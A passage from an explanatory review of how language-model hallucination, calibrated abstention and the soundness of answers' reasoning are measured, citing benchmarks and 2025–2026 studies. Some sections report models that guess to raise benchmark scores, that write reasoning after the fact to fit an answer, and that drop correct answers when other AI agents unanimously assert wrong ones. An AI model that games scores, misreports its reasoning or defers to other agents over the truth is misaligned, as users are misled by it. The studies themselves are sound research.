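The current results page from Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate the same way. The test's instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident and say that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

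In the first results, from November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, which implies a net score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, which implies a net score of about −6. Haiku therefore scored higher than GPT-5 with fewer than half as many correct answers.

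According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 led version 1.1 in late October 2026 with a net score of 48. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67, which is 12 points below its accuracy of 79%, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Even the leading model therefore gives a wrong answer about 57% of the time when it fails to give the right one. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third with 8%. A low rate is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, because a model that knows little can achieve it by declining most questions.

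Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains that the company's overall ranking of models gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. This can penalise right answers. If Claude Fable 5.2 had correctly answered another 1% of the questions instead of declining them, its higher accuracy would have added 0.10 points to its overall score, but its hallucination rate would have risen from 57% to 60%, which would have subtracted 0.14 points. The net score does not have this problem.

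### Why right-or-wrong marking encourages guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess partly because most influential tests give an abstention the same mark as a wrong answer. They examined ten tests from popular leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that might give any credit for "I don't know". Even under its marking guide, that reply could rank below a fair answer with factual errors.

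Under such marking, an abstention scores 0, while a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues also assume that developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and models. A change that makes a model guess more often instead of admitting uncertainty will then look like an improvement, so they conclude that models learn to guess.

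The step about guessing follows from arithmetic, and the review of tests supports the premise about marking. The premise about developers is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues did not test it by training models under different marking rules. Marking also doesn't explain where the false answers come from. Kalai and colleagues trace them to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. Under simplified assumptions, the researchers prove that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has had only this stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

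Their comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA shows how accuracy can favour guessing.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when told to always guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 21.8% |

With the ordinary prompt, o4-mini had the higher accuracy, but GPT-5-mini would have scored better on every other measure in the first table. Its F-score would have been 0.234 against 0.209, and its right answers minus wrong ones would have been −5 points against −56. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy, so o4-mini's earlier lead came from guessing more often. GPT-5-mini gained only 5.8 points of accuracy by answering an additional 62% or so of the questions. Fewer than one in ten of these extra guesses were right, so declining those questions had mostly been sensible.

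*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that even better models will never reach 100% accuracy, because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can still avoid false answers by abstaining. The results for Claude Fable 5.2 support part of this argument, since despite its high accuracy, when it fails to answer a question correctly it usually gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

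### Setting a penalty for wrong answers

One remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero when

p > L / (1 + L).

To make answering worthwhile only when p exceeds a threshold t, the test designer sets L / (1 + L) equal to t, which gives

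L = t / (1 − t).

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, which is the rule behind AA-Omniscience's net score. A threshold of 75% needs a penalty of 3. The preprint of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives 2, but the version Kalai and colleagues later published in *Nature* gives 3. The table applies the rule to the running example.

| Threshold | Penalty | Score if it answers all 80 | Score if it answers only at 90% confidence |
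|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 38 |
| 50% | 1 | 20 | 26 |
| 75% | 3 | −40 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | −220 | −70 |

At a threshold of 75%, answering everything scores 50 − 3 × 30, or −40, while answering only at 90% confidence scores 38 − 3 × 12, or +2. At a threshold of 90%, the model would do best to decline every question and score 0.

The penalty also lowers an overconfident model's score. At a threshold of 50%, a model that used its own confidence percentages to decide when to answer would also give its 60% answers. Only 40% of those are right, so it would score 20 instead of 26. At a threshold of 85%, it would still give its 90% answers. Only 76% of those are right, so it would score −30.

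Large penalties also magnify mistakes in the answer key. With a penalty of 3, marking a right answer wrong lowers the score by 4 points, because the 1 point it should have earned is lost and 3 more are subtracted. One mistake like this would change the running example's score from +2 to −2. For hard-to-verify questions, a high threshold therefore requires a very reliable key or a large margin of error around the score.

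Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and several national exams have done it. Kalai and colleagues also propose that test designers state the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model will score best under one threshold and a bold model under another, but stating it could in principle let one model do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains.

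Kalai and colleagues tested the effect of the scoring rule with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged the answers inconsistent. This lowered the accuracy of all four models, with GPT-5 falling from 49% to 42%. But when the prompt stated a penalty of 1, the method raised every model's score, with GPT-5 rising from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question.

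A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject a method that reduces false answers. But the same penalty also favoured the method when the researchers applied it without stating it. The method raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28, so the penalty alone can correct the developer's incentive. Stating the rule mainly gives the model a chance to adjust. The researchers also found a gain under a stated penalty of zero, but that result is less relevant because they had changed the method so that the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained.

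### Whether models follow a stated threshold

An open rubric works as intended only if models can apply it. In all but one case in the tests by Kalai and colleagues, models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still did not abstain enough. Without the consistency check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so declining every question would have earned them a higher score.

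Smaller models followed the rule much less well. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia and other factual questions. At a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained 5.5 percentage points less often at 90% than at 50%, although the rule requires them to abstain more often. A researcher who saw only the rise from 20% to 91% could easily conclude that the models were responding to the stakes, when they were responding to the added line.

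The models' poor knowledge of their own chances of being right does not fully explain this. In another experiment, Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was right and asked whether to give it or abstain. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means applying it exactly. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they judged their own answers under the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points.

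Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found more reason for optimism. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two other large models SimpleQA questions with four answer options, measured each model's confidence, then let it abstain. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the other factors they considered, such as how easily a search could find relevant information. When they altered Gemma's internal activity to resemble its activity when confident, it abstained less, and the opposite change made it abstain more. When they varied the threshold in the instructions, the models used their confidence to decide when to abstain.

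Their prompt told the model to choose an answer, rate its confidence in it, and compare the rating with the threshold. Moon's prompts left these steps to the model, which may explain part of the difference, along with the size of the models. But a model can use its confidence to decide when to abstain and still apply the wrong threshold. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions in the study by Kumaran and colleagues when the threshold was 10%. A blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so the model should almost never have abstained.

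Scoring incentives may not fully explain why models guess. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found internal signals in ten open models that distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

### Training that rewards abstention

A penalty could also reduce errors by making a model refuse more questions, including many it would have answered correctly. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer −1, and "I don't know" a reward r that they varied. Answering gives a higher expected reward than declining when p − (1 − p) exceeds r, where p is the probability of being right, so the threshold for p is (1 + r) / 2. The table gives the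 percentages of right, wrong and declined questions after training.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen 4B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10.3 / 41 |

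At the highest reward for declining, Granite declined every question. This follows from the scoring rule and is not a failure of training. When Granite answered everything, it was right about half the time and scored about 0 per question, while declining everything scored 0.3. It could have done better only by picking out answers with more than a 65% chance of being right.

Qwen's extra refusals were partly selective. Before training, when the prompt offered "I don't know" as an option, Qwen got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong. Training with a reward of 0.3 removed about 17 points of each, whereas random refusals would have removed more than two right answers for every wrong one. Right and wrong answers fell equally, so the difference between them stayed at about 38 points. The training was therefore worthwhile only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does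 good. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

Rewarding abstention can also have no effect. On mathematics problems, Granite almost never replied "I don't know" before training, so there were almost no such replies to reward, and after training it never gave that reply. Supervised training on examples of the reply helped Granite start using it, but Granite then answered many fewer problems correctly.

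Moon found that trained abstention can depend heavily on wording. After training at thresholds of 50% and 90%, OLMo 3 7B answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold. At 75% it answered 1% of questions, but more than 90% when Moon added the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words". The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored above zero at 75%, a threshold not used in its training.

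### Accuracy-coverage curves

Each score above describes a model at one level of caution, while an accuracy-coverage curve shows how accurate the model is at every level. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers. To draw the curve, a researcher makes the model answer every question, ranks the answers from most to least confident, and calculates the accuracy of the top 10%, the top 20% and so on.

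The running example gives two points on the curve, 76% accuracy at 50% coverage and 62.5% at 80% coverage. Completing the curve would require answers to the 20 questions the model declined. If 4 of those were right, the curve would end at 54%. The cautious model has 87.5% accuracy at 40% coverage. If it got 9 of its other 60 questions right, its curve would end at 44%. The two curves would then cross, so the cautious model would be better for someone who wants only the safest answers, and the model in the running example would be better for someone who needs an answer to every question.

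The curve also contains the scores under every penalty. At threshold t, the score per question is

coverage × (accuracy − t) / (1 − t).

For the running example at 50% coverage and a threshold of 75%, this is 0.5 × 0.01 / 0.25 = 0.02, the +2 per 100 questions found earlier. Some answers can lower the score even when overall accuracy is above the threshold. At 80% coverage, the model's accuracy of 62.5% is above a 50% threshold, but the last 30 answers are right only 40% of the time, so leaving them out raises the score from 20 to 26.

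Moon's results show the difference between moving along such a curve and staying at one point. In one condition, the model could either answer or reply "I abstain". In the other, Moon made it answer every question, converted its P(True) into a calibrated probability, and kept only the answers whose probability was above the threshold. The figures are averages over the 12 small models.

| Threshold | Model decides: coverage | Model decides: accuracy | External threshold: coverage | External threshold: accuracy |
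|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

When the models decided for themselves whether to answer, coverage and accuracy hardly changed with the stakes. With an external threshold, they gave many more answers when the stakes were low and fewer, more accurate ones when the stakes were high. Moon had calibrated P(True) using graded answers from the same set of questions, which made the task easier. After calibration on TriviaQA, the method answered too many PopQA questions at a threshold of 75% and did worse than declining every question. This is a serious limitation for hard-to-verify questions, because graded answers to similar questions may not exist.

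A curve is harder to rank than a single number. For models that choose from fixed options and give each a probability, Artificial Analysis publishes a Decision Score that averages over all thresholds. Let p be the model's confidence in its answer, and let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If p is above the threshold t, the answer counts and earns c. Otherwise the question goes elsewhere, which is worth t. Averaging over every t from 0 to 1 gives pc + (1 − p²) / 2, and multiplying by 100 gives the company's formula:

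50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²).

The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer, so the measure rewards both accuracy and well-calibrated confidence. The curve depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so it does not reveal overconfidence. The running example's 80 answers would have an average Decision Score of 69.7. But this average gives a 10% threshold the same weight as a 90% threshold, so a hospital that would act only on nearly certain answers would learn more from the low-coverage end of the curve.

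## Structural correctness of an answer

None of the scores described so far would detect the false step in the Tordesillas reply. That step is an error of structural correctness, a term with no settled definition. Some researchers use "structural" to mean that a model's probabilities obey the laws of probability, while others use it to mean that a model ranks its own replies in a stable order. Many who study the reasoning behind answers never use the word.

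Most of this work is about either support or coherence. An answer is supported if the steps, facts and sources offered for it are correct and lead to it. A model is coherent if its answers and probabilities on related questions are consistent with each other. An expert can judge support from a single reply, but has to compare several to judge coherence.

### Right answers without sound support

Suppose experts check the reasoning behind the 80 answers in the running example. Of the 50 right answers, 35 have sound support, 30 of them at 90% confidence and 5 at 60%. The other 15, like the Tordesillas reply, lack sound support. Of the 30 wrong answers, 6 have sound support, 2 at 90% confidence and 4 at 60%.

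A valid mathematical proof cannot support a wrong answer, but good evidence about a fact can, because it is rarely conclusive. A model might correctly report that a novelist grew up in Lyon, where her family had lived for generations, and conclude that she was born there, when her mother actually gave birth on holiday in Geneva. An expert could reasonably accept that support, but one who accepted only conclusive evidence would reject all 6 of these cases and probably many of the 35. A support figure therefore means little unless the researcher states which standard the expert applied.

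Only 35 of the 80 attempted answers (43.75%) are right and have sound support. The share is 60% among answers given with 90% confidence and 16.7% among those given with 60% confidence. Much of that difference is because the 90% confidence answers are right more often. Among the right answers alone, confidence only weakly predicts which have sound support (AUROC 0.66).

Someone who needs only the answer to a hard-to-verify question usually can't confirm it and may have to judge it by checking the facts behind it. A false step could then lead them to reject a right answer, though it does them no harm if they accept the answer.

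### Confidence in each piece of evidence

A faulty step is easier to locate in the answer to a multi-hop question, which needs several linked facts. In *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models*, Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2025) had models write their evidence as triplets of subject, relation and object, such as (Akira Kurosawa, year of first Academy Award, 1951). The models gave a confidence for each triplet as well as for the answer.

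In their example, the question is whether Quentin Tarantino or Akira Kurosawa won an Academy Award first. The model correctly answers Kurosawa, with a confidence of 0.8. Its evidence is that Tarantino first won in 1994 and Kurosawa in 1980. The answer key gives 1951 for Kurosawa, but the error doesn't change the answer because 1980 is also before 1994. The model's confidence is 0.9 for the Tarantino triplet and only 0.3 for the false Kurosawa triplet.

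The best method for finding such cases used repeated sampling. Ishii and colleagues drew ten replies to each question and chose the set of triplets that appeared most often. The confidence in each triplet was the share of the ten replies that contained it. If all ten replies name Kurosawa but only three give 1980, the answer has a confidence of 100% and the triplet with that date has 30%. The replies can agree on the answer but disagree on the date because almost any date in Kurosawa's career leads to the same answer. Because the reasoning needs every fact to be right, they used the lowest triplet confidence to judge the whole reply.

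The test used 1,000 Japanese questions and 300 English ones. GPT-4.1 compared the triplets with a key, and its marks for evidence matched a human's in 93% to 95% of the cases checked. The table shows how well, measured by AUROC, each kind of confidence identified correct answers that came with false evidence.

| Model and language | Confidence in the answer | One confidence for all the reasoning | Lowest triplet confidence |
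|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, Japanese | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Japanese | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4, Japanese | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1, English | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.82 |

The middle column is not quite comparable with the others, because its figures come from stated confidence and theirs come from repeated sampling. When the researchers used stated confidence throughout, triplets still did better than answers, but by only 0.01 for Phi-4 and at most 0.14 for any model. Splitting the answer into facts helps, but much of the gain in the table also depends on sampling.

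Sampling still misses errors that a model repeats every time. Ishii and colleagues examined 90 false triplets that appeared in all ten replies. About half contained a number or date close to the right one, such as 1873 for 1871. In 38%, the model confused similar people, companies or places, and in another 10% it copied a detail from the question. For example, when asked which of two cities has the azalea as its flower, it would write that the first one does.

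Right answers with false evidence can be common. Ishii and colleagues report that their earlier study found them in 31% of cases on the same Japanese question set. The comparable figure for the running example is 15 of 80 attempts, or 19%.

Asking for evidence also changes the answers. Compared with a prompt that asked only for an answer and a confidence, a prompt that also asked for triplets with their own confidences raised accuracy by 12.6 points for GPT-4.1 mini, 11.6 for Llama 4 Maverick and 6.9 for Phi-4. The calibration error of the answers fell by 0.097, 0.182 and 0.069. Higher accuracy alone lowers an overconfident model's calibration error. The error fell by more than accuracy rose only for Llama 4 Maverick, so the other two models were probably no better at judging their answers. A researcher who reports support should therefore take accuracy and confidence from the same replies,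 because a prompt that didn't ask for evidence would have produced different answers.

### Grading the reasoning as a whole

Many explanations don't divide neatly into triplets, so some researchers have a language model rate the whole text. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this method to rate replies from nine open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics and science questions. They sampled 16 replies to each question and measured confidence by averaging the probabilities of each reply's least likely tokens. They kept the most confident 10% of each model's replies on each test, because systems that choose among several replies often pick the most confident one.

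GPT-4o mini rated a sample of these replies from 1 to 5 on whether the reasoning was internally consistent, flowed logically, took useful steps and stayed factual. The score is the average rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The table compares this score with accuracy for four of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Filtered Reasoning Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.5% | 68.1 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 68.9% | 69.7 |
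| DeepSeek R1 7B | 68.2% | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B | 42.9% | 79.9 |

Qwen2.5 7B came first on accuracy and seventh on reasoning, while the smallest DeepSeek model came eighth on accuracy and second on reasoning. But the two scores are based on different replies, since accuracy uses one reply to every question and reasoning uses only the most confident replies.

Accuracy on confident replies doesn't explain the differences either. Phi-4 Reasoning's most confident replies were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 77.1% for DeepSeek R1 7B, but Phi-4 scored 18.8 points lower on reasoning. Pathak and colleagues found that Phi-4 often reached a solution quickly and then repeated itself. The repetition raised its token probabilities, and therefore its measured confidence, but lowered its reasoning score. Repetition is bad writing, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the support for an answer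 was false.

The score also fits factual questions poorly. Ratings for consistency, flow and usefulness were highly correlated (0.90 to 0.98), while factuality was largely separate. Three quarters of the score therefore measures roughly the same quality. A reply that argued perfectly from a false fact could receive a 5 on each of those three ratings and a 1 on factuality, for a score of 75. The grader was only moderately reliable. Its ratings came within one point of human ratings 78% of the time, and a one-point margin is lenient on a five-point scale.

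*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a mismatch between answer and reasoning in 38% of 480 attempts. A model tried 160 puzzles three times each, and a second model judged the written reasoning without regard to the answer. The 38% includes both right answers with flawed reasoning and wrong answers with sound reasoning, so the share of lucky answers must be lower. In the running example, the same calculation gives 21 of 80 attempts, or 26%, with 15 lucky answers and 6 wrong answers with sound support. The puzzles also required the model to work out a rule from examples and apply it. A model can understand a rule and still misapply it, but recalling a name or a date offers few chances for that kind of error, so the 38% is not a reliable estimate for factual questions.

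In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) gave six open models multiple-choice questions on history, government and world facts, in six languages. They removed the final answer from each reply and asked another model which option the remaining reasoning led to. The reasoning failed to lead to the model's own answer in 0.9% to 3.1% of English replies, depending on the model, and in 8.5% to 13.3% of Korean replies. Among wrong answers, the rate was higher, at 3.4% to 12.9% in English and 18% to 28.1% in Korean, so a mismatch is a useful warning sign of a wrong answer.

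The exact rates are uncertain, because the evaluating model chose the same option as human annotators in only 62.5% of 24 test cases. That 37.5% disagreement is far larger than the English rate of 1% to 3%. The researchers also translated the Korean replies into English before evaluating them, which may have introduced mismatches.

This test does not check whether the stated facts are true. The Tordesillas reply would pass, because anyone who accepted its account of the treaty would also answer 1494. Together with the 31% that Ishii and colleagues report, the low English rates suggest that support for factual answers fails mostly because the stated facts are false, and less often because they are true but support a different answer. The two studies used different models, languages and questions, so this comparison is rough.

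### Whether written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

A model may not have reached its answer through the support it gives, even if that support is sound. It could produce 1494 from memory and then write any account that fits. Ovalle and colleagues cite several studies in which written reasoning differed from the process behind the answer, including some in which models justified an answer after the fact. Their own test can't detect such justifications, because reasoning written to fit an answer will also lead to that answer.

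A model generates each token from all the text before it, so evidence can influence an answer only if the model writes it before the answer. This is a good reason to ask for the evidence first. Ishii and colleagues found that models were more accurate when they wrote triplets first, which suggests that evidence written before an answer often does influence it.

These findings are compatible, because writing evidence can improve answers on average even if a particular answer did not depend on every step. In the Kurosawa example, the model would probably have given the same answer with almost any date. To test whether a single answer depended on a step, a researcher can change that step, have the model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes.

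Whether the model used the support it gives matters little to someone checking one answer, because true facts that establish an answer do so regardless of how the model found it. It matters more for predicting how the model will do on other questions. In the running example, the 35 right answers with sound support are a good sign for similar questions only if the model used that support.

### Three tests of coherence

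*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) used three rules to test whether a model's confidences on related questions could all come from a single set of probabilities.

One rule is that confidences in rival answers must add up to 100%. Suppose a model is asked several times who directed the film *Rashomon*. It sometimes answers Akira Kurosawa with 90% confidence, sometimes Kenji Mizoguchi with 80%, and sometimes Yasujirō Ozu with 70%. The total is 240%, though only one of the three can have directed it. Philosophers often explain the fault in terms of betting. Someone with these confidences would pay 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if Kurosawa was the director and 80 cents for a similar ticket on Mizoguchi, spending $1.70 to get back at most $1.

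Under the product rule, a model's confidence in its answer to a two-step question should equal its confidence in the first step times its confidence in the second, given the first. To give the birth year of the director of *Rashomon*, a model needs to identify Kurosawa and know that he was born in 1910. If it is 80% confident that Kurosawa was the director and 70% confident that he was born in 1910, its confidence in 1910 as the answer to the full question should be 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. A confidence of 75% would be 19 points too high.

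Under the entailment rule, a question can't deserve more confidence than a question it entails. Here, answering the full question requires Kurosawa's birth year, so confidence in the full answer should not exceed the 70% confidence in that year. A confidence of 75% breaks this rule by 5 points. A confidence of 60% would satisfy it but still break the product rule by 4 points.

Matta and colleagues applied the rules to a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, using 1,500 SimpleQA questions and a set of two-step questions. They sampled 16 replies to each question.

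| Measure | Stated confidence | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square calibration error | 0.778 | 0.251 |
| AUROC | 0.559 | 0.825 |
| Mean departure from a total of 1 | 5.055 | 0 |
| Mean departure from the product rule | 0.060 | 0.257 |
| Questions that broke the entailment rule | 4.9% | 31.0% |

Agreement had the best calibration of the signals tested, yet it broke the entailment rule on 31% of questions. Stated confidence was much worse calibrated, and it seemed to obey the product and entailment rules only because it was nearly always close to 100%. A model that wrote 100% after every answer would pass both tests perfectly. The test of rival answers did show the problem. Stated confidence had a departure of 5.055, which means that the confidences for one question added up to about 600% on average, as if the model were certain of six different answers. Agreement's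 perfect result on that test is not evidence in its favor, because shares of the same samples always add up to one.

P(True) failed more clearly. Its confidences in competing answers should sum to 1, but the sum was off by 4.132 on average, and its confidences deviated from the product rule by an average of 0.268.

### Why a broken rule may not mean incoherence

Some of the violations may come from the tests. The product rule assumes that a model can reach the right final answer only through the right first fact, but a wrong first fact can also lead there. Suppose a model is asked in which country the director of *Rashomon* was born, and it gives 60% to Kurosawa and 40% to Mizoguchi. If it is 95% confident that each was born in Japan, it should be 95% confident in the answer "Japan". As Matta and colleagues apply the product rule, the model's confidence should be 0.6 × 0.95, or 57%, so a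 coherent model would appear to violate the rule by 38 points.

The same kind of question can break the entailment rule. If the model is 90% confident that Kurosawa was born in Japan and 99% confident that Mizoguchi was, its confidence in the full answer should be 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.99, or 93.6%. This is more than the 90% it gives when told that the director was Kurosawa. The rules are therefore safest for questions whose answers are hard to get right by accident, such as exact birth years.

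Chance also produces violations, because 16 samples give only a rough estimate of agreement. If a model's true agreement were 70% on both the full question and the simpler one, the full question would come out higher about 42% of the time. If its true agreement were instead 80% on the simpler question, this would still happen about 19% of the time. Some of the 31% is therefore probably noise. Matta and colleagues argue against this by showing that another fault, sensitivity to rewording, became more visible with more samples, but that experiment did not measure violations of the entailment rule.

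Smaller experiments with five other models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gave violation rates between 14% and 40%, with standard errors of 7 to 9 points. Matta and colleagues conclude that calibration and coherence are unrelated, but both improved when they told Llama 3 8B to think step by step. Its calibration error fell from 0.271 to 0.212, and its mean departure from the product rule fell from 0.244 to 0.144.

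A genuine violation could still mean either that the model's underlying probabilities are incoherent or that they are coherent but the confidence signal measures them inaccurately. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, offer some evidence for the second explanation. They trained classifiers on the internal activity of 12 models to estimate the probability each model assigned to a statement, alone or given another statement. Making these probabilities fully coherent typically required adjusting them by only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject. But they trained the classifiers on conditional statements labelled according to logical rules, which may have produced some of the coherence. They also tested only simple statements about cities, medical treatments and word meanings, not multi-hop questions.

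### Whether neighbouring facts fit together

Coherence may also indicate how firmly a model will stick to a correct answer. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 30B on 995 questions that it had answered correctly in all 30 samples. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8% after it read a conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer. For example, it had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when the other agents named him.

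To predict which facts would hold up, the researchers wrote questions about neighbouring facts, such as other details of Viana's career. Their neighbour-consistency score is

p(target) × [p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m]^(1/m),

where p(target) is the share of samples that answer the original question correctly and p₁ to p_m are the shares for its m neighbours. If the model always answers the original question correctly and answers four neighbours correctly 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the time, the score is the fourth root of 0.36, or 0.77. The score is strict, since one neighbour that the model always gets wrong brings it down to zero.

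For each of four models, Xu and colleagues took facts that the model got right every time and compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. In these tests, simulated agents gave a wrong answer or discussed true facts about the person or thing the wrong answer named. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percent.

| Model | Highest-scoring facts | Lowest-scoring facts |
|---|---|---|
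| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7 | 28.3 |

Accuracy fell less for facts with coherent neighbours in every model, although both groups had appeared equally certain under repeated sampling. The size of the fall depends heavily on the set-up. In a later test of Qwen3 30B, accuracy when the agents were unanimous was still 81% for the high-scoring facts and about 62% for the low-scoring ones, far above the 33.8% in the first experiment.

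Written reasoning did not reliably reduce the fall. Asking Qwen2.5 to reason before answering increased the fall for its low-scoring facts from 25.7% to 31.6%, which is further evidence that written reasoning can change an answer. Asking Qwen3 to reconsider after answering reduced the fall from 28.8% to 16.0%.

Xu and colleagues did not match the groups on popularity, which may explain part of the difference between them. Another model rated the high-scoring facts at a median popularity of about 7 out of 10, compared with about 4 for the low-scoring facts. The high-scoring facts were also easier. A model has probably read a popular fact many times, which could make its answer hard to change whether or not the neighbouring facts fit together.

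Dies and colleagues controlled for something similar by comparing claims to which a model assigned equal probability. To score a claim's stability, they took other claims the model does not reject and calculated the share that, if assumed true, would leave the model's probability for the original claim above a threshold. If 176 of 200 such claims leave it above the threshold, the stability is 0.88. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's assessment of less stable claims changed more when a user repeatedly challenged them. Because the compared claims started out equally probable, differences in initial confidence are less likely to explain the whole effect.

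Resisting pressure can be a mistake. Someone who once read that Viana held the post might reasonably reconsider if several colleagues named Palis. Xu and colleagues also trained a model to give the same answer in different contexts. Its accuracy under pressure on newly taught facts was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the best ordinary training. They warn that the same training could make a model hold on to a false belief when shown evidence against it.

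### What coherence can show without an answer key

Incoherent answers can show that a model is overconfident even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a researcher repeats 20 of the questions that the model in the running example answered with 90% confidence, and each time the model gives an answer incompatible with its first, also with 90% confidence. At most one answer to each question can be right, so at most 20 of the 40 answers are right. Their mean confidence is 90% and their accuracy is at most 50%, so the model is overconfident by at least 40 percentage points. In general, if k mutually incompatible answers to a question have a mean confidence of m, the confidence gap is at least m − 1/k.

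This argument doesn't require an answer key, so it also works for unsolved questions. However, someone must still decide which answers are incompatible, and the question must have only one right answer. For example, Perl and Reines shared a Nobel Prize, so a model can correctly be nearly certain of both, even though its confidences add up to close to 200%. The calculation also describes the 40 answers as a group, so it can't show which ones are wrong.

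Coherent answers can still be wrong. Suppose a model is 90% confident that Mizoguchi directed *Rashomon*, 10% confident that Kurosawa did, and 90% confident that Mizoguchi was born in 1898. If it gives 81% to 1898 as the director's birth year, its probabilities are coherent, but its preferred answers for both the director and the birth year are wrong.

Some tests of coherence need an answer key. Matta and colleagues gave the model the correct first fact before asking the second part of a two-step question. Neighbour consistency needs a correct answer for every neighbour. Xu and colleagues used nearly eight neighbours per question, which language models and then human experts checked. Neighbours could still be useful when they are easier to check than the original fact. For example, an anatomist might quickly confirm a model's other claims about hummingbird bones before attempting a dissection.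 However, Xu and colleagues tested only questions that the models had already answered correctly, so their results don't show whether coherent neighbours make an unchecked answer more likely to be right.

In *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently a model ranks its own reasoning, which requires no answer key. They sampled five replies to each question, had the same model compare pairs of them, and built a ranking from the comparisons. They repeated the comparisons and ranking five times with different pairs and measured how much the ranking changed. A model might rank the replies' reasoning differently each time even if all five give the same wrong answer and agreement is therefore 100%.

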